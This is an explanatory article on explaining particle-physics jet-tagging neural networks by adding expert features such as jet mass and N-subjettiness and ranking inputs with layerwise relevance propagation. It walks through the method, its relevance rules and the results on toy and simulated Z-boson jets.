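# Adding hand-designed features to a deep network to explain what it learned

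## What would it mean to explain a network with expert features?

A deep neural network is a function with very many adjustable parameters, which a computer fits to examples. Its builders can measure how often it is right without knowing how it reaches its answers. One way to investigate this is to retrain the network with a few quantities that specialists already understand added near its output, then check whether the new network relies mainly on them. If it does, those quantities may explain what the original network was doing. *Explainable AI for ML jet taggers using expert variables* (Agarwal, Hay and colleagues, 2020) sets out this method for particle physics, using networks that identify the origin of particle jets.

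### Jets and the numbers that describe them

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the proton collider at CERN near Geneva, produces quarks and gluons at high energy. Each one turns into a narrow spray of particles, called a jet, before it can reach a detector. Heavy short-lived particles such as the top quark and the W, Z and Higgs bosons also produce jets because they often decay to quarks. When such a particle moves fast enough, its decay products travel so close together that the detector software reconstructs them as one jet.

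Jets of this kind are far rarer than jets from light quarks and gluons. Physicists want to pick them out because many measurements of known physics and many searches for new particles depend on them, as *Accuracy versus precision in boosted top tagging with the ATLAS detector* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2024) explains for the top quark. Larkoski (2024), in *QCD Masterclass Lectures on Jet Physics and Machine Learning*, describes the general aim as using the particles that detectors record to establish the properties of the initiating particle, which nobody can measure directly. A classifier for this task is called a tagger.

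A tagger can receive a jet as raw, or low-level, input. One common form is a particle list, which gives the momentum, energy and direction of each particle, or around 200 numbers for an average jet in the ATLAS study. Another is a jet image, which ATLAS made by laying a grid of 64 by 64 cells over the two angles that specify a particle's direction. The brightness of each cell depends on the transverse momentum (momentum perpendicular to the beams) of the particles in it. Most cells are empty.

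An expert feature is a single number that a specialist designed to differ between one kind of jet and another. It is computed from the same particles, so it contains only information that is already in the full particle list, and it leaves out most of it.

Jet mass is the best known. It is the mass that a single particle would have if it carried the jet's total energy and momentum. For a narrow jet of nearly massless particles it follows from the transverse momenta $p_{T}$ and the angular distances $\Delta R_{ij}$ between pairs:

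$$m^2 \approx \sum_{i<j} p_{T,i}\, p_{T,j}\, \Delta R_{ij}^2$$

A jet that contains all the decay products of a W boson has a mass near 80 GeV (gigaelectronvolts, the field's usual unit of energy and mass).

N-subjettiness, written $\tau_N$, measures how well N narrower sprays, or subjets, describe the jet. The calculation places N axes inside the jet and adds up each particle's transverse momentum times its distance to the nearest axis, then divides by a normalising factor:

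$$\tau_N = \frac{\sum_k p_{T,k}\,\min(\Delta R_{1,k},\dots,\Delta R_{N,k})}{\sum_k p_{T,k}\,R}$$

Here R is the radius parameter of the jet. Physicists mostly use ratios. *Jet mass and substructure of inclusive jets* (2012) explains that a $\tau_2/\tau_1$ near zero means two subjets fit much better than one. A low $\tau_3/\tau_2$ suggests three subjets, which a top quark produces when it decays to three quarks.

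Particle multiplicity is the number of particles in the jet. It helps separate gluon jets from quark jets because a gluon carries a larger colour charge (the charge of the strong force) than a quark, so it radiates more and produces more particles (Vent, Winterhalder and Plehn, 2025, *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers*).

Theorists divide such features by whether they are infrared and collinear (IRC) safe. Larkoski, Moult and Nachman (2017), in *Jet Substructure at the Large Hadron Collider*, define a safe quantity as one that is insensitive to infinitely soft emissions (particles of vanishing energy) and exactly collinear ones (a particle splitting into two that fly in parallel). Safety guarantees that theorists can calculate the quantity step by step from quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of the strong force. *More QCD Masterclass Lectures on Jet Physics and Machine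 Learning* (Larkoski, 2026) points out that safety also matters in experiments, because every detector has a finite angular resolution and cannot tell a parallel pair from a single particle.

Jet mass passes the test because, in the formula above, a particle of zero momentum adds nothing and splitting one particle into two parallel ones leaves the sum unchanged. N-subjettiness also passes, provided that the method for choosing the axes is itself safe. *Identifying Boosted Objects with N-subjettiness* (2010) argues that this follows from its being linear in the particles' momenta. Multiplicity fails because adding a zero-momentum particle or splitting one particle into two raises the count by one.

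### Why physicists wanted an explanation

Taggers used to work from expert features. In the mid-2010s, physicists began training deep networks on low-level input instead, and many of these networks outperformed the older taggers. Physicists usually measure performance by the AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct acceptances against false ones. In *Mapping Machine-Learned Physics into a Human-Readable Space*, Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson (2020) explain the AUC more intuitively as the probability that the classifier f scores a randomly drawn signal jet higher than a randomly drawn background jet.

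$$\mathrm{AUC} = P\big(f(x_{\text{signal}}) > f(x_{\text{background}})\big)$$

A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Physicists also report background rejection, which is the total number of background jets divided by the number the tagger wrongly accepts when it is set to keep a fixed share of the signal.

The ATLAS Collaboration compared six top-quark taggers on detailed simulations of its detector.

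| Tagger | Input | AUC | Background rejection, keeping 50% of signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParticleNet | particle list | 0.961 | 156 |
| Particle flow network | particle list | 0.950 | 93 |
| Dense network | particle list | 0.945 | 73 |
| Expert-feature baseline | 15 expert features | 0.937 | 47 |
| Energy flow network | particle list, IRC-safe design | 0.894 | 24 |
| ResNet 50 | jet image | 0.872 | 18 |

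ParticleNet, which links each particle to its neighbours before combining them, lets through less than a third as much background as the expert-feature baseline. But two other networks with low-level input did worse than the baseline. The image network came last, perhaps because a uniform grid distorts the readings of a detector whose cells vary in size. The energy flow network weights each particle by momentum, which makes its output IRC safe but also nearly insensitive to soft particles. The particle flow network, which has a very similar structure without that weighting and with a few more inputs, did far better.

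Some of the information the strongest networks use therefore seems to come from soft radiation, where theory gives the least guidance. *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026) notes that ATLAS and CMS, the LHC's other general-purpose experiment, both now use IRC-unsafe information in their taggers without a rigorous theoretical account of why it helps.

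Faucett and colleagues asked "what has the machine learned?" and gave practical reasons for asking. Physicists mosttrain taggers on simulated jets, so a network may have learned a quirk of the simulation. The ATLAS comparison lends this worry some support, because the best-performing taggers also had the largest uncertainties when the collaboration varied the simulated physics and detector response. A handful of expert features is easier to check and calibrate one at a time than hundreds of raw inputs. If the network has found something real that specialists overlooked, they would also like to know what it is. Faucett and colleagues asked the same question about a network that only matches the human design, because it may have found the same strategy or a different one that works equally well.

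### What kind of explanation the method offers

A network processes its input in layers. In the simplest design each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each and applies a non-linear function. The numbers that emerge just before the final layers are the learned representation. ParticleNet-Lite, the compact network that Vent and colleagues studied, turns each jet into 64 of them. Write $h(x)$ for the learned representation of a jet x, and $g$ for the final layers. The low-level network, the one that needs explaining, is then

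$$f(x) = g(h(x))$$

An augmented network receives the expert features $e(x)$ as well, joined to the learned representation, and a new round of training fits the whole:

$$f_{\text{aug}}(x) = g'(h'(x),\, e(x))$$

Agarwal and colleagues call the added features XAUG variables, for "expert augmented". The primes in the formula indicate that retraining gives the augmented network its own weights, so its learned representation may not resemble the low-level network's.

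How much such a network can explain depends on what counts as an explanation. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) distinguishes two properties that physicists often conflate. Interpretability concerns a model's structure, meaning whether a person can understand, or at least approximate, how it gets from input to output. Explainability concerns its scientific content, meaning whether a person can connect what they have understood to existing knowledge of the subject. Newton's law of gravity has both. A network layer whose filters one can plot, but cannot relate to any physical quantity, has some interpretability but no explainability. On this account, no model has explainability without interpretability, because one has to identify some component or behaviour of a model before connecting it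 to physics.

The expert-feature method mainly offers explainability. Jet mass has a meaning in QCD independent of any network, so physicists can discuss and dispute the behavior of a tagger whose output depends on it. The method offers little interpretability, however. Agarwal and colleagues rank inputs by relevance, the share of the output that an attribution method assigns to each input. Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, object that such methods identify which inputs matter without showing how the network combines them.

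The method is also better suited to checking ideas than to finding them, because it can rank only the expert features that someone thought to supply. Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025) observe in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* that it is usually easy to test whether a network has learned a concept one already has in mind, but very hard to discover a concept with no initial idea.

A more serious difficulty is that the network being inspected is a substitute for the original. Wetzel and colleagues warn that a substitute model works differently from the original and can be a highly unreliable source of explanations for it. They add that people can still gain understanding from a substitute that is wrong in places, as they do from idealised models throughout science. How much the objection matters depends on what someone wants to claim from the augmented network.

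### Four things that "capture" can mean

Agarwal and colleagues reported that expert features can sometimes "capture the behavior of the classifier completely". This could mean at least four different things, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to another.

The weakest kind of explanation is sufficiency, which means that the expert features alone allow the task to be done as well as the low-level input does. To test it, a researcher trains a classifier on only the features and compares its AUC with that of a network trained on the raw data. The result depends heavily on the network chosen for comparison. A classifier trained on ATLAS's fifteen features performs worse than ParticleNet but comfortably better than the image network. A researcher who had trained only the image network might have concluded that the features captured all the useful information in the jet.

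Decision agreement is stricter than equal performance because it requires two classifiers to rank the same jets in the same order, mistakes included. Classifiers with equal scores can still disagree. For example, two taggers with an AUC of 0.9 each misorder one signal-background pair in ten, so if they misorder different pairs, they disagree on a fifth of all such pairs. Even two classifiers that agree completely could compute their outputs in quite different ways.

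The augmented network relies on jet mass if its output changes when the mass is removed, for instance by replacing it with a fixed value. Researchers often cite high relevance as evidence of reliance, though it is less direct evidence than removal. Because the augmented network receives the mass as an input, neither kind of evidence shows whether the low-level network was computing the mass, a rough approximation of it, or something unrelated.

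Only the remaining claim, that the low-level network encodes or uses a feature, is about the network's internals. A network encodes a feature if the feature can be read out of its internal activations. Researchers test this with a probe, a simple model trained to predict the feature from the learned representation. Using jet mass as an example, Gambhir and colleagues point out that a successful probe does not imply that later layers use the mass, and that a probe may fail just because it was poorly trained. To establish use, researchers have to intervene on the network and see whether its output changes.

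An invented sample shows how much these claims can differ. Suppose every signal jet has a mass between 70 and 90 GeV and contains 50 to 60 particles, while every background jet has a mass between 10 and 30 GeV and contains 20 to 30 particles. Within each class, mass and particle number vary independently. A low-level network that only counts particles reaches an AUC of 1, and so does a classifier that uses only jet mass, so mass is sufficient. The two classifiers also order every signal-background pair the same way, although their rankings within each class are unrelated. An augmented network could easily come to rely on mass, since either number separates the classes perfectly.

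Yet the low-level network doesn't use mass. Spreading a jet's particles further apart without changing their number raises the mass but leaves the output unchanged. Nor can anyone recover the mass of a particular signal jet from its particle count. A probe trained on both classes together would still find a strong correlation with mass, because the heavier jets in this sample also contain more particles. The difference would show up with a new kind of background, such as light jets of 20 GeV with 55 particles, which the mass classifier would reject but the network would accept.

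## How is the augmented network built, and how are its inputs ranked?

Agarwal and colleagues add the expert features late, after most of the network has already processed the raw data. The expert features e(x) bypass the convolutional or recurrent layers that produce the learned representation h′(x), and join it in a single list of numbers. A small dense network, in which every number in one layer feeds into every number in the next, then turns that list into a decision. Each number in its first layer is

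$$u_k = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_i W_{ki}\,h'_i(x) + \sum_j V_{kj}\,e_j(x) + b_k\Big)$$

The weights W multiply the learned representation, the weights V multiply the expert features, and $b_k$ is a constant called the bias. Taking the maximum with zero is the non-linear step, called a rectified linear unit (ReLU).

### Why the features join late

When the input is an image, expert features fit more naturally beside h′(x) than beside the raw pixels at the start of the network. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights (filters) across the image and responds to patterns among neighbouring pixels, but jet mass has no position or neighbours. The numbers in h′(x) come later in the network and describe larger patterns in the jet.

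Agarwal and colleagues argue that joining the two there lets a simple network learn from more abstract properties of the jet. They also wanted to reduce the number of inputs. If the features contain all the information needed for the task, a physicist can discard the convolutional layers and keep a small dense network with a few inputs.

Joining the two kinds of input late also keeps them separate until the dense layers, which makes it easier to work out how much each contributes to the output. However, the expert features then cannot influence how the filters process a particular jet. A filter cannot treat the same pattern differently in a heavy jet and a light one, although the dense layers can.

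### The three networks

Agarwal and colleagues built three networks on this plan. They tried each one on artificial toy jets, which four numbers describe completely, and then on simulated jets. In the simulation the signal is a Z boson decaying to two bottom quarks, and the background is jets from ordinary quarks and gluons. The versions for simulated jets look like this:

| | Image network | Particle-list network | Recurrent network |
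|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level input | image of 16 by 16 pixels | 17 quantities for each of 20 particles | momentum and two angles for each of 20 particles |
| Layers before the junction | three convolutional layers | four convolutional layers for each quantity | three recurrent layers |
| Expert features added | full set | full set | $\tau_2/\tau_1$ and the number of charged hadrons |

The image network has 32 filters in each convolutional layer, measuring 5 by 5, 3 by 3 and 2 by 2 pixels. A dropout step then ignores a random 20% of the convolutional output during training, so that the network cannot depend on a few values. A max-pooling step keeps the largest value in each 2 by 2 block. The expert features join at this point, and dense layers of 64 and 128 units lead to the final probabilities for signal and background.

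Agarwal and colleagues report that the toy version has 154,178 trainable parameters. That total is consistent with a learned representation of 2,048 numbers (32 filters, each giving an 8 by 8 grid) plus four expert features. If so, 131,072 of the weights entering the first dense layer belong to the learned representation and only 256 to the expert features.

The particle-list network takes the 20 particles with the highest transverse momentum, in order. Each of the 17 quantities has its own convolutional layers, whose filters slide along the list, covering three neighbouring particles at a time. The quantities include each particle's charge, type and position of origin. Position matters because hadrons containing bottom quarks travel a short distance before they decay. Agarwal and colleagues took the particle types and positions directly from the simulation and acknowledge that this is too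 simple for a realistic tagger.

The recurrent network processes the list in ten steps of two particles each, passing a summary of the earlier particles to each new step. Agarwal and colleagues found that pairs worked better than single particles or the whole list at once. The network was still about ten times slower than the convolutional networks, so they gave it fewer inputs and only two expert features, which makes its ranking hard to compare with the other two.

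The full set of expert features covers several kinds of information:

- the jet's momentum, direction and mass, along with its groomed mass, which is the mass after an algorithm has removed soft particles at wide angles
- N-subjettiness values, the angle between the two subjets and the way they share the momentum
- the numbers of charged hadrons, neutral hadrons, photons, muons and electrons
- the pull angle, which describes the pattern of soft radiation
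- the largest distances from the collision at which any of the jet's particles originated, measured across the beams and along them

Some of these features overlap. Taggers have usually left out the mass, but Agarwal and colleagues included it, arguing that the N-subjettiness values already determine it. When two features carry the same information, training can divide the weight between them in many ways without changing the output, so the choice of features affects how high each one ranks.

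### Preparing the inputs

Before the network receives the image, software centres it on the subjet with the higher transverse momentum and rotates it until the other subjet points straight down. It then rescales all distances so that the second subjet is always one unit away, divides every particle's transverse momentum by the jet's total, and flips the image if necessary so that the brighter half is on the right.

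These steps make jets easier to compare, but they also remove information. For a jet made of two narrow subjets that carry fractions z and 1 − z of the transverse momentum, the mass formula reduces to

$$m^2 \approx z(1-z)\,p_T^2\,\Delta R^2$$

The processed image retains z but not the total transverse momentum $p_T$ or the distance ΔR between the subjets, so the image network cannot calculate the mass and can at best estimate it from correlated properties. Adding the mass as an expert feature therefore gives the augmented network information that the low-level network lacked. The particle list retains both $p_T$ and ΔR.

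The expert features need rescaling too, so that the network doesn't favour a mass of 90 GeV over a momentum fraction of 0.3 just because the number is larger. For each feature, Agarwal and colleagues took equal numbers of signal and background jets, calculated the mean and standard deviation, and cut the distribution off three standard deviations either side of the mean. They then rescaled the values so that the lowest was 0 and the highest was 1, with any outliers placed at those two ends.

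### Dividing the output among the inputs

Once the augmented network is trained, the next task is to measure how much each input contributed to its output. Agarwal and colleagues chose layerwise relevance propagation (LRP) because it is simple to use and interpret, though they say that other attribution methods would also work. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It starts with the output for one jet and works backwards, dividing the output among the numbers in the last layer, then dividing each of those portions among the numbers in the layer before, until it reaches the inputs. In the ideal case nothing is gained or lost on the way:

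$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_k R_k^{(l+1)} = \sum_j R_j^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(1)}$$

Here $R_j^{(l)}$ is the relevance of the jth number in layer l. In an augmented network, the relevances of all the pixels and expert features should add up to the output.

The basic rule divides a neuron's relevance in proportion to what each input contributed. A neuron is one of the numbers in a layer. If input j has value $a_j$ and reaches neuron k through weight $w_{jk}$, it contributes $a_j w_{jk}$, so

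$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}}\,R_k$$

A neuron with inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and 1 receives contributions of 2 × 0.5 = 1 and 3 × 1 = 3, so its output is 4. If this neuron is the network's output, its relevance is also 4, and the rule assigns 1 to the first input and 3 to the second. If it is in a hidden layer and receives a relevance of 8 from later layers, the rule assigns 2 and 6.

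Sensitivity, unlike relevance, measures how fast the output changes when an input changes. Here the sensitivities are the weights, 0.5 and 1, whatever the inputs are. Samek, Arras and colleagues point out in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* that a useful explanation should also depend on whether a feature is present in the example.

The basic rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 3 and −2.9, the denominator is only 0.1, so the inputs receive 30 times and −29 times the neuron's relevance. The epsilon rule prevents this by adding a small number ε to the denominator, with the same sign as the sum:

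$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik} + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\sum_i a_i w_{ik}\big)}\,R_k$$

With ε = 1, the two multipliers fall to about 2.7 and −2.6. Some relevance is also lost. In the first example, the inputs now receive 0.8 and 2.4, and the remaining 0.8 disappears. Weakly active neurons lose a larger share of their relevance. A neuron whose contributions total 9 passes on nine tenths of its relevance, while one whose contributions total 0.5 passes on a third. A larger ε therefore lowers the scores of inputs that act through many weak neurons.

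The alpha-beta rule takes another approach and treats positive and negative contributions separately:

$$R_j = \sum_k \left(\alpha\,\frac{(a_j w_{jk})^+}{\sum_i (a_i w_{ik})^+} - \beta\,\frac{(a_j w_{jk})^-}{\sum_i (a_i w_{ik})^-}\right) R_k, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

The plus sign keeps positive contributions and replaces the others with zero, and the minus sign does the reverse. With α = 1 and β = 0, only positive contributions count. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows that this version is easy to program by copying the layer, setting the copy's biases and negative weights to zero, and using the copy to divide the relevance.

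The rules can give quite different results. Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a neuron whose output and relevance are both 2.

| Rule | First input | Second input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Epsilon, with ε = 1 | 2 | −0.67 | 1.33 |
| Alpha-beta, with α = 1 and β = 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Alpha-beta, with α = 2 and β = 1 | 4 | −2 | 2 |

Three of the four conserve relevance, so conservation alone cannot show which is right. Bach and colleagues defined LRP as a set of constraints that different algorithms can satisfy. They gave an example of a rule that conserves relevance but misleads, because it assigns the same sign to every input, including those that pushed the output in the opposite direction.

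### The settings Agarwal and colleagues used

For the two convolutional networks, Agarwal and colleagues used the epsilon rule in the dense layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. Their conference slides give α = 1 and β = 0 (Agarwal, Hay and colleagues, 2021, *Explainable AI for ML Jet Taggers*). This combination is common, and Samek and colleagues recommend it for typical image networks. They reason that after several convolutional layers it is hard to tell whether an individual pixel had a positive or negative effect, and that counting only positive contributions spreads relevance over groups of pixels.

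Because the rules are combined, an augmented network calculates scores for the image and the expert features differently, even though they appear in the same ranking. Expert features enter at the dense layers, so only the epsilon rule determines their scores. The image's relevance also passes back through the pooling step and three convolutional layers under a different rule, and positive and negative amounts that reach the same pixel partly cancel.

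The value of ε is another choice, and Agarwal and colleagues do not report theirs. Values used elsewhere vary widely. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used 1 for images of tissue, Samek and colleagues used 0.001 for a network that answers questions about pictures, and the default in Julia-XAI's *API Reference*, the documentation of an LRP library, is 0.000001. The alpha-beta settings also matter. In tests on 1,000 photographs, *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2026) found that too high a β made the scores worse at identifying the pixels a network's output depended on.

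Biases also break conservation. If the neuron with contributions 1 and 3 also has a bias of 1, its output is 5, but the inputs still receive only 1 and 3, and the remaining 1 goes to the bias. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their settings do not conserve relevance at each layer and consider this a minor drawback. It may well be minor for ranking inputs, but it means that a score is not strictly a share of the output.

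Because the network has biases, feature scaling affects relevance. Suppose an output equals 5e, where e is a feature scaled from 0 to 1. A jet with e = 0.4 has an output of 2, and the basic rule assigns all of it to the feature. Now suppose we subtract the average value, 0.4, from the feature before training, and the network learns the equivalent function 5e′ + 2. The output for the same jet is still 2, but e′ is 0, so the rule assigns all of the output to the bias. The rule in effect measures each feature against zero, and scaling determines which jets have a value of zero. Under the scaling that Agarwal and colleagues chose, most features are positive for a typical jet and so can receive relevance. This scaling also suits the epsilon rule, which Samek and colleagues justify for layers with positive inputs.

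The rules above apply only to sums, but the recurrent network's layers also contain gates, which multiply one number by another to control how much information passes through. Suppose a gate of 0.5 multiplies a signal of 4 to give 2. Samek and colleagues describe three ways to divide a relevance of 2 between the gate and the signal: all of it to the signal, half to each, or in proportion to their values, which gives the signal about 1.8. Giving it all to the signal worked best in experiments on a similar type of recurrent network. Agarwal and colleagues mention only that they used the epsilon rule throughout.

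The way the network is coded can also affect its LRP scores. The recurrent network includes batch normalisation, a step that rescales numbers during training. Zennit's *Getting started*, the guide to another LRP library, warns that LRP can assign different scores to equivalent arrangements of this step and its neighbouring layers.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated their scores with iNNvestigate, a library that offers many attribution methods through one interface. In *iNNvestigate neural networks!* (2018), its developers, Alber, Lapuschkin and colleagues, called what the library does "analyzing". They deliberately avoided the words "explaining" and "interpreting" and left the interpretation to users.

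### From scores to a ranking

LRP produces a separate set of scores for every jet. An image network with 20 expert features, for instance, has 256 pixel scores and 20 feature scores per jet. Agarwal and colleagues reduced these to one bar per expert feature and one bar for the whole image:

1. For each jet, find the largest absolute score of any single pixel or feature, and divide all the scores by it.
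2. Add up the absolute scores of all the pixels to get one image score.
3. Average the absolute score of each feature, and the image score, over all jets.

For N jets, with $M_n$ as the largest absolute score in jet n, the bars are

$$S_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{|R_{j,n}|}{M_n}, \qquad S_{\text{image}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\sum_{p}|R_{p,n}|}{M_n}$$

where p runs over the pixels. For the particle-list network, the same sum runs over all 17 quantities of all 20 particles, or 340 scores.

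The first step, dividing each jet's scores by the largest score in that jet, prevents jets with very large scores from dominating the average. It can also reverse the order of two features. Suppose mass and particle number score 10 and 6 for one jet, and 1 and 2 for another. Mass ranks first on the plain average, with 5.5 against 4. After the division, mass scores 1 and 0.5 while particle number scores 0.6 and 1, so particle number ranks first, with an average of 0.8 against 0.75. Neither order is wrong, because the plain average gives more weight to jets with large scores while the normalised average treats all jets equally.

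The second step favours the image. No expert feature can score more than 1, but the image score can be as high as the number of filled pixels. For example, a jet might have a relevance of 2 for mass, −1 for another feature, 0.03 for each of 50 pixels and −0.03 for each of another 50. Dividing the absolute values by 2 gives mass a score of 1 and the other feature 0.5. The image scores 100 × 0.015 = 1.5 and ranks first, although no pixel has even a fiftieth of the relevance of mass. Adding the signed pixel scores before taking the absolute value would give the image a score of 0. Samek and colleagues add signed scores this way to combine the numbers that represent one word. Adding absolute values is reasonable if the aim is to count every use the network makes of the image, but it makes the image bar hard to compare with the bar of a single feature. This affects the published results, in which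 the image ranked above every individual expert feature on simulated jets.

Taking absolute values also hides whether a feature supported or opposed the decision. However, it prevents positive and negative scores from cancelling, which could make an important input look irrelevant when scores are averaged over signal and background jets. In another talk titled *Explainable AI for ML Jet Taggers*, Agarwal, Hay and colleagues (2021) showed image heatmaps in which signal jets had mostly positive relevance and background jets mostly negative. Agarwal and colleagues recovered some of the lost information about direction by plotting each feature's relevance against its value.

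### Repeating the training

Training starts from random weights, so the same network trained twice on the same data ends up with different weights. When Agarwal and colleagues trained their toy image network four times, the four versions performed almost identically and agreed on the most relevant features, but differed in how much relevance went to the minor ones. The differences persisted with both small and large training samples. Agarwal and colleagues attribute them to the error measure that training reduces, which barely changes when the network shifts its weights among minor features and so does little to guide those weights to the same values each time.

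To address this, they trained each network four times, averaged the relevance scores and showed the spread between trainings as an error bar. They recommend doing the same for the network's predictions and not trusting any difference smaller than the spread, because retraining could reverse it.

Four trainings give only a rough idea of the spread. If the scores follow a bell curve, a standard deviation calculated from four values is uncertain by about 40%. The error bars also cover only the variation from retraining. All four versions share the same expert features, scaling, LRP rules and method of adding up pixels, so a different choice for any of these could move a feature by more than its error bar.

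## Did a few expert features capture the network's behaviour?

Agarwal and colleagues first tried the method on artificial jets, where they knew which features separated signal from background because they had put the difference there themselves. Two of their three networks relied mainly on those features, while the third was about as accurate but drew mostly on the raw data. They then tried simulated jets from Z bosons, where the expert features alone did well but a network that also had the raw data did better.

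### The toy jets

Each toy jet consists of two subjets with ten particles apiece. The jet's total momentum is 1, and the subjets carry shares z and 1 − z. The angle between them is θ, and the particles of each subjet lie within a radius, $r_1$ or $r_2$. Agarwal and colleagues generated one million of these jets, half signal and half background, and turned each into an image of 16 by 16 pixels. The radii and the scatter of particles within them follow the same distributions in both classes, so the classes differ only in z and θ:

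| | Signal (bell curve) | Background (exponential) |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum share z | mean 0.2, standard deviation 0.03 | mean 0.03 |
| Angle θ | mean 0.5, standard deviation 0.09 | mean 0.01 |

These distributions barely overlap. The chance that a random background jet has a larger θ than a random signal jet is less than one in a million, so θ alone gives an almost perfect classifier. For z the chance is

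$$P(z_{\text{bkg}} > z_{\text{sig}}) = E\big[e^{-z_{\text{sig}}/0.03}\big] \approx \exp\left(-\frac{0.2}{0.03} + \frac{0.03^2}{2\times 0.03^2}\right) \approx 0.002$$

which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.998. Agarwal and colleagues call the task trivial and report an AUC close to 1 even without expert features. The toy therefore cannot show whether the features improve a network. It can only show where the relevance goes when they are available.

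Before adding any features, Agarwal and colleagues calculated relevance scores for the image network's input pixels. Signal images, unlike background images, have a distinct second subjet below the centre. The scores were consistent with this difference, since a separate subjet in that area supported a signal decision and counted against a background one. They concluded that the network was learning the position and intensity of the subjets, which correspond to θ and z.

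The evidence is stronger for z than for θ. As described, the toy images also show the second subjet at a fixed distance from the first, whatever θ is. The most obvious remaining difference is brightness, because the second subjet carries about 20% of the momentum in a typical signal jet and about 3% in a typical background jet.

Agarwal and colleagues then retrained the network with z, θ and the two radii as expert features, expecting it to make almost no use of the image. In all four training runs, z and θ received by far the most relevance. The image's relevance, summed over 256 pixels, was only between 0.0 and 0.1. They regard this remainder as an artefact of training.

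They also ranked the inputs separately for each jet. The momentum share z usually came first and the image usually last, below even the two radii, which contain no information about the class. z also usually ranked above θ, although θ separates the classes better. The ranking evidently reflects something other than how informative each input is.

Plots of the four networks' outputs against z and θ looked nearly identical, with a smooth transition between the classes. Plots of relevance against the same two features were only broadly similar. For both features, relevance was greatest far from the region where the classes overlap.

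The particle-list network gave much the same result, with z and θ ranking highest in relevance when averaged over four trainings. By contrast, most of the recurrent network's relevance stayed on the particle list, particularly on the momentum shares of individual particles, although its accuracy was comparable. Agarwal and colleagues point out that these shares contain the same information as z, because they add up to z in one subjet and to 1 − z in the other. They interpret this to mean that all three networks use the same leading variable, but the recurrent network uses it in a different format.

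The recurrent network also had a less distinct boundary between the classes, and its relevance scores varied more from one training run to the next. Agarwal and colleagues suspect this is because the network processes all the quantities of two particles at a time. Feeding it one quantity for many particles might work better, but would take much more computing.

Their reading is reasonable, but it exposes a weakness in the method. The recurrent network received z as an input, and z was almost enough for the task, yet the network still relied mainly on the particles. A researcher who had trained only this network might have concluded that the expert features were missing something. High relevance for the raw data therefore does not show that the features are insufficient, including for the simulated jets.

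### The simulated jets

For the second experiment, Agarwal and colleagues used Pythia, a program that simulates particle collisions. Each signal collision produced two Z bosons. From every collision, signal or background, they kept the jet with the highest transverse momentum, provided that it had

- a transverse momentum above 200 GeV
- exactly two subjets
- a groomed mass between 50 and 150 GeV

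This left 552,000 jets, half signal and half background. They also adjusted the simulation so that both classes had similar transverse momenta, which partly prevents a network from separating them by momentum or mass.

Requiring two subjets and a mass fairly close to the Z boson's (91 GeV) removes many background jets that would be easy to reject. But the simulation has no detector, so the networks receive exact momenta and particle types. Agarwal and colleagues warn that their performance figures are too optimistic and recommend looking at the differences between networks.

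Relevance was spread over many more features than in the toy. Five or six scored above 0.3, about a dozen between 0.1 and 0.3, and another five or six below 0.1. The networks depended most on jet mass with and without grooming, a few jet-shape features, and the features that record how far from the collision the particles originated. The momentum share and the angle between subjets, which correspond to z and θ in the toy, separated the classes much less clearly.

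Some of the patterns make physical sense. In the particle-list network, a rescaled groomed mass between 0.35 and 0.4 tended to favour signal, while values just outside tended to favour background. If the scale runs from 50 to 150 GeV, that range is 85 to 90 GeV, close to the mass of the Z boson. The network also combined features. It identified background jets by a low $\tau_3$ at high mass or a high $\tau_3$ at low mass, and it used the difference between the groomed and ungroomed masses, which indicates how much soft radiation the jet contains.

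On average, the image ranked above each individual feature, but Agarwal and colleagues add in conference slides that either the image or one expert feature, $d_{z,\max}$, came first, depending on the training run. This feature is the largest distance along the beams at which any of the jet's particles originated. In the other convolutional network, the particle list came first in every run. Because the image and list scores are totals, neither result shows that raw data mattered more than expert features.

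One of the most relevant features in the augmented network is $d_{z,\max}$, which helps to identify bottom quarks. The low-level image network has no direct access to this information, because a jet image records only where momentum goes, not where particles came from. Despite its high rank, $d_{z,\max}$ can therefore explain little or nothing about the image network.

### How well each network performed

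The table also converts each AUC into the number of signal-background pairs per 1,000 that the network ranks in the wrong order. Flavour information here means the number of particles of each type and the largest distances at which particles originated.

| Network input | AUC | Misordered pairs per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.932 | 68 |
| Expert features without flavour information | 0.957 | 43 |
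| Recurrent network's particle list, with or without two expert features | 0.975 | 25 |
| All expert features | 0.976 | 24 |
| Image and all expert features | 0.984 | 16 |
| Particle list and the five most relevant expert features | 0.994 | 6 |
| Particle list and all expert features | 0.995 | 5 |

The expert features alone beat the image by a wide margin, even without flavour information. This is partly because they include the jet's momentum and the distance between its subjets, which image processing removes.

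Even so, the network that combines the image with all the features misorders 16 pairs per 1,000, compared with 24 for the features alone. The larger network may have trained better, but the most direct interpretation is that the image contains useful information that these features miss. This result is the paper's best evidence that the features do not capture everything on simulated jets.

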